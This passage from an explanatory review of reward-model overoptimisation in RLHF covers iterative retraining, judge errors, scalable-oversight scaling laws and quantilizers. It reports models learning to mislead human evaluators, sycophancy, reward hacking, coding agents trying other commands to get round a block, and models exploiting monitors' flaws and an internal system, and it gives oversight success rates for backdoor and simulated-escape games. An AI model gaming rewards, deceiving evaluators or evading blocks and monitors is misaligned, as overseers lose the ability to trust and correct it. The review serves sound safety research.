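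They also compared the full distributions of scores, because a proxy can match the gold model's average while giving too many answers very high scores, and an optimiser will favour those answers. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured the difference between the two distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, this difference grew again at high KL, most rapidly in the first round. So the proxies were still inaccurate far from their training data, even when the average scores had moved closer together.

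This statistic can also miss errors, because it compares the two sets of scores regardless of which answer received which score. If the gold scores were symmetric around their mean, a proxy that reversed their order would show no discrepancy. A small value is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise.

### Resetting the policy or carrying it forward

In the most robust variant, every round trains the same base policy for 6,000 steps, while the proxy improves. This resembles the rare-flaw example with n held fixed while q shrinks, which is the favourable order of limits. The experiment shows that a better proxy makes a given amount of optimisation safer, but it doesn't test whether the proxy can improve fast enough when the amount of optimisation also grows each round.

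Carrying the policy forward between rounds is closer to a joint limit, because the optimisation accumulates to 24,000 steps over four rounds. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the policy was reset each round, with comparisons sampled in the same way, it improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform. Reinforcement learning makes the better sampled answers more probable, so it has little to select from if they are all alike. Comparisons between near-identical answers also give the next reward model very little to learn from. Starting from a mix of old and new weights worked better on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

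These results are not strong evidence that updates fail in a joint limit. The carried-forward policy was optimised against reward models trained on samples of constant size, so the data did not grow with the accumulated optimisation. The first round also went far beyond the point where the gold score peaked. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, overly long rounds lead to losses however many there are. A better test would carry the policy forward in short rounds, pool all the comparisons and vary the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues themselves stress that stopping early is important when the policy isn't reset.

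Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee from performative prediction may not apply, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy. Their experiment also leaves out errors by the judge, since the gold model is correct by definition.

### Thousands of short rounds in a toy problem

A policy did go through 4,000 short rounds without a reset in a toy problem studied by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy chooses a point y in a ten-dimensional space, and its true utility is

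U(y) = 10 · exp(−0.2 · ‖y − y*‖²),

where y* is the best point. In each round, the policy takes 15 steps towards higher proxy reward. The reward model, a small neural network, then receives the exact utility of five new points and trains on the latest 50.

With two hidden layers of 32 units, the policy first approached the best point and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*. In their explanation, the policy moves to wherever the reward model scores too high, and by the time retraining corrects that error, the policy has moved to another.

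Two changes largely prevented the collapse over five random seeds: enlarging the hidden layers to 256 units and keeping all the data. The latest 50 data points cover only ten rounds, so a reward model trained on them can forget what it learned about places the policy has left. Keeping 500 data points did not consistently help, but with the full history, which grows to 20,000, the policy approached the best point. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results with pooled data and larger reward models.

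The full-history run comes closest here to a successful joint limit, but its conditions were favourable. The policy's step size fell from 0.05 to 0.001 during training, so the optimiser slowed down while the data accumulated. The reward model also received exact utilities instead of comparisons, and the true utility had a single smooth peak.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a correction to the policy's reward. If the reward model r trains on the true utility of an output y, a single small step changes its score for y by an amount proportional to

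−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ∇r(y) measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The score falls if it was too high and rises if it was too low. Adding this expected change to the reward penalises overrated outputs before the next update. In practice, U is unknown, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from the difference between the last two reward models.

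They derive the correction from the behaviour of a policy that accounts for its influence on future reward models, and they argue that such a policy would correct itself. Their exact formula doesn't fully support this, because it favours any output whose label would raise the next reward model's scores for the policy's outputs in general, whether or not those outputs deserve it. The practical correction counts only the label's effect on the score of the labelled output, which an accurate label moves towards the truth. The protection therefore depends on this simplification and on accurate labels. A system that anticipated updates for its own ends might have no reason to adopt the simplification.

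Another experiment tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers and was trained on the one with the highest corrected score or, in the standard method, the highest proxy score. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences, favouring answers to which it assigned higher probability. A larger language model then judged the trained policies' truthfulness on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the true preferences in its correction won 63% of comparisons against the standard method, and the policy trained with the estimated error won 55%.

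These win rates don't directly measure overoptimisation, because the judge assessed truthfulness while the preferences rewarded probability. The comparisons also can't show whether retraining the reward model is better or worse than keeping it fixed, because all the policies trained against reward models that kept changing.

### Updating the reward model without new comparisons

New comparisons are expensive, so several methods make better use of old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. They argue that without such a correction, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the base policy, because the reward model fits the wrong distribution of answers. Retraining after every policy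 update would take too much computation, so they retrain the reward model only occasionally.

Reweighting can't supply answers that are missing from the data. Even a large collection of the base policy's answers may contain very few that resemble those of a policy 10 nats away, and the corrected reward model has to rely on those few.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, labels the highest-scoring answer to each prompt the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser, then trains part of the reward model on these pairs. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy computes its next token. In one set of experiments, they compare R2M with a fixed reward model and with a simpler variant that updates only the final scoring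 layer and doesn't use hidden states. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length in the two chat tests.

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

The simpler variant helped a little in chat but did considerably worse than the fixed reward model in summarisation. This is a risk of training a reward model on its own labels. If a flawed answer scores highest, it is labelled the winner, and the update may raise its score further. R2M did better in all three tests, which Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute to the information in the hidden states.

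After training, R2M agreed with 77% to 79% of the preferences in a test set, compared with 72% for the fixed model. This measures only average fidelity. The R2M policies also moved further from the base policy, so within the range tested, stronger optimisation went together with better results. The final win rates don't show how close the policies were to a peak.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) likewise alternates between updating the policy and the reward model, without new human labels. It trains the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs, assuming that policy updates improve those outputs. This assumption is false once the policy has begun to overoptimise, and the update could then train the reward model to score worse answers higher.

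Iterative data smoothing changes the labels of the existing comparisons, but not the answers or the policy that wrote them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, motivate it with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, standard training ranks it infinitely far above the first, and an unlimited optimiser always chooses it.

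The method gradually replaces the labels, which record only which option won, with the reward model's estimated probabilities of winning. Options that annotators have rarely compared then have little influence. This guards against trusting a single label too much, but unlike new comparisons, it can't establish whether the third option is good. If annotators compared the first and third options ten more times, the chance of ranking the third above the first would fall from 27% to about 5%.

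### Looking for the proxy's errors

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool the reward model, then adds them to that model's training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit and led to better policies.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results for Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A language model preferred the policies trained with the more robust reward models. Those policies also had lower KL divergence from the base policy, so they may have done better partly because they had changed less.

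Another option is to leave the reward model as it is and change the rest of the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 of the policy's answers for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and it can add one new penalty. A second language model checks every answer for the penalised habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty lapses once its habit stops appearing.

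Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. They used an external benchmark for each task as a stand-in for true utility:

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
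| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised the peak and cut the later decline by more than half, but did not eliminate it. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

With penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it had without them, until a penalty for that opening took effect. Some delay is unavoidable with such small samples. Each has 32 answers, two for each of 16 prompts, and a penalty requires evidence from at least two prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 1% of answers, a sample has only about a 4% chance of providing that evidence, compared with 84% if the habit occurs in 10% of answers. The method therefore tends to catch habits that have already begun to spread,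 and could easily miss a rare but very harmful flaw.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. Policies still exploited the retrained model, and adding penalties during training still improved the results. Comparisons covering the habits from one training run teach the reward model about those habits, but a new policy can develop others.

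## Errors of the judge that retraining does not remove

Retraining brings a reward model closer to whoever or whatever supplies the labels, such as a group of annotators, another language model or a set of automatic tests. Let G be the grade that this judge would give an output on average over many attempts. The proxy's error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − G) + (G − V).

A reward model's scores can be wrong because the model mispredicts the judge or because the judge is wrong. New comparisons reduce the first kind of error, and annotators' random mistakes average out as labels accumulate. But if most annotators prefer confident answers even when these are wrong, more labels only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

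### The judge as a fixed proxy

Suppose retraining works perfectly, so that U equals G for every output. Training then optimises the judge's approval. If the judge's errors stay the same while optimisation pressure grows without bound, the original argument applies again, with the judge as the fixed proxy.

The outcome again depends on the kind of error. If the judge is never off by more than ε, the designer loses at most 2ε of true utility. More selection still helps if the errors are normally distributed and independent of true utility, but rare blind spots are more dangerous.

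The rare-flaw example illustrates this with a reward model that improves quickly. When the optimiser draws n candidates, the reward model's own flaws affect only a fraction 1/n² of the base policy's outputs. In the last column, the judge wrongly gives the top score to one further output in a million.

| Candidates n | True utility if the judge is always right | True utility if the judge has a blind spot |
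|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | −8.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | −63 |

With a perfect judge, the reward model improves fast enough and true utility approaches 1, but if the judge has the blind spot, true utility goes to −100 however fast the reward model improves.

Experiments with a gold reward model can't show the effect of the judge's errors, with or without retraining, because they define G as equal to V. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this source of overoptimisation the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this behaviour, but a second viewpoint could have exposed it.

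### People who judge optimised answers

Studying the judge's errors requires real judges and a separate way of establishing the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

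In the question task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct decisions earned higher pay.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, out of an average of 34. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

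| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. One of those programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

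When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

However, part of the evidence comes from a questionable set-up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the original study's code and finds that training cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. It estimates that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were given no passage, so the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right.

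They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because people with little time can't check long texts either. The critics respond that the original paper did not mention these choices. They also found shortened inputs in about a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if the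 shortening explained most of the programming result.

The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when the training signal can't detect correctness. The learned persuasiveness carried over to people who, unlike the reward model, had the passage. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where correct answers are often the easiest way to score well. But the corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether those answers had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues also measured only the start and end of training, so their results don't show how evaluators' errors grow as optimisation pressure increases.

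In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the highest evaluator rating to more than 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language on a marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models how optimisation pressure changes the rate at which a system endorses users' false beliefs. In a simple case, the judge gives a bonus b to answers that agree with the user and otherwise scores them no higher or lower than other answers. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(b/λ). If 10% of the base policy's answers endorse a false belief, the share rises to 45% at b/λ = 2 and 86% at b/λ = 4. It approaches 100% as the penalty goes to zero, however small the bonus. Retraining estimates the bonus more accurately but doesn't remove it.

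### Automated graders

Many current systems train against automated graders, which developers can repair when they find an exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that when the Qwen Team blocked some of the actions its coding agents could take on an outside site, the agents tried other commands to get round the block. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designer didn't intend, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward this behaviour. In *Steering RL Training*, adding monitors reduced reward hacking, but in some cases the model learned to exploit the monitors' flaws. These accounts show that new exploits can follow repairs, but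 they don't give the share of repairs that last. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit graders more often, although their methods have become more sophisticated.

### Giving the judge help

One reply to the fixed-judge argument is that the judge can improve too. An AI assistant can point out errors in an answer for the judge, or two models can argue opposite sides in front of it. The judge then has to improve fast enough to keep up with the system it evaluates.

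Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap in capability. In four games, one language model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, and the researchers use its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard as a measure of general capability. If the overseer's game rating is Δ points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

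1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)),

which is 36% for a gap of 100 points and 9% for a gap of 400.

Within a certain range, game ratings rise roughly linearly with general capability. Suppose the overseer's rating rises by *a* points for each point of general capability, and the opponent's by *b* points. To keep its chance of winning constant, the overseer must gain *b/a* points of general capability for every point the opponent gains.

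The ratio varied between games. In a debate about factual questions, stronger judges did better while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, which favours oversight. When one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code, the attacker's rating rose faster, which favours the attacker. But stronger attackers did better because their backdoors worked more often, not because working backdoors were harder to detect.

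Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Detecting backdoors in code | 10.0% |
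| Simulated escape of an AI system | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in the debate game is right half the time, so even the highest rate is barely better than chance. The rates fall further as the capability gap between the judge and the system it checks widens. These results support assisted judging only if that gap stays small.

The failure rate also has to fall as oversight is repeated. If each of k occasions has a probability p of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure on all of them is (1−p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, that is about 37% after 100 occasions. To keep this chance constant as k grows, p has to fall in proportion to 1/k, just as the rare flaw had to become rarer in proportion to 1/n.

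The study tested whether models could defeat oversight when prompted to, not the effect of optimisation pressure. It didn't train them against a particular judge, and such training might find weaknesses that a prompted model would miss.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks can be graded without relying on anyone's impression. A program either passes a test or fails it, and software can verify each step of a formal proof. As optimisation gets stronger, such checks have to cover more of the ways in which an output can pass without doing what the designer wants. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiments, training on two easy tests led to programs that fooled people, whereas training on the full set of tests improved correctness.

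Even a thorough test may check the wrong thing. On a coding benchmark, a correct fix passes the tests whether the model worked it out or looked it up. The coding-tool company Cursor found that 63% of the successful solutions by one leading model, Opus 4.8 Max, on a public benchmark came from looking up a known fix. When Cursor closed off the sources of those fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

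This was a company's own study of evaluation, not training, but it shows that designers have to secure a test's surroundings as well as the test itself. It doesn't show that checks improve as fast as models do. Other tasks, such as giving personal advice, often have no comparable check.

### Noticing that a measure has failed

People often replace a measure when they notice that it has stopped tracking the goal. In the forum debate about catastrophic Goodhart, one participant argued that most things work only because people do this. If so, the judge is fixed only until someone notices the problem.

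Optimisation can make a flaw easier to notice. In the rare-flaw example, only one in a million of the base policy's outputs is flawed, but when each output is selected from 10,000 candidates, about 1% of the selected outputs are. Experts who check 300 selected outputs have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed output. They also have to recognise the flaw, which the original judge failed to do.

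Some failures are obvious. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but which also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it produced more of these answers, which were then used to train later models. A persuasive wrong argument is harder to spot. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators were fully confident in more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, so the people best placed to report a problem had less reason to do so.

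A measure can be replaced in time only if an independent check improves along with the optimiser and people act on its results quickly enough. Any delay in acting counts towards the interval in the speed condition for updates. In another case that Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and the company found out only when the system crashed. The company patched the system, but it did not respond fast enough to prevent the models from finding another way to misuse it within days.

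### Limiting the pressure

A designer can also limit optimisation pressure. Anthropic, for example, paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in 2026, according to its post as quoted in *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*. Stopping at the right point is harder, because a designer who sees only the judge's grades can't tell when true utility peaks.

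Another option is to build the limit into the selection method. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper, which Gao and colleagues list among the proposals for reducing overoptimisation. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction f, instead of taking the highest scorer. No output becomes more than 1/f times as probable as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/f times the base policy's. The bound holds whatever errors the reward model or the judge makes, because the proof uses only the base policy's probabilities.

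With the one-in-a-million flaw, picking from the top 1% gives an expected true utility of 0.98, picking from the top 0.01% gives about zero, and picking from the top millionth gives −100. Selecting less strictly often lowers the proxy score only slightly. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.01% average 4.0. Selecting a hundred times as strictly therefore adds only 1.3 standard deviations to the proxy score, but makes the limit on harm a hundred times as high.

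Nothing has to improve if f stays fixed, but to lower f without raising the limit on harm, the designer has to reduce the base policy's expected harm in the same proportion. Better reward models don't reduce that harm, and a base policy that imitates people may also imitate their harmful actions.

The limit also weakens with repetition. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable. The same happens in repeated training if each round starts from the previous round's policy, because k rounds allow a factor of (1/f)ᵏ. Restarting from the original base policy keeps the factor at 1/f, and that policy was also the most robust starting point in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.
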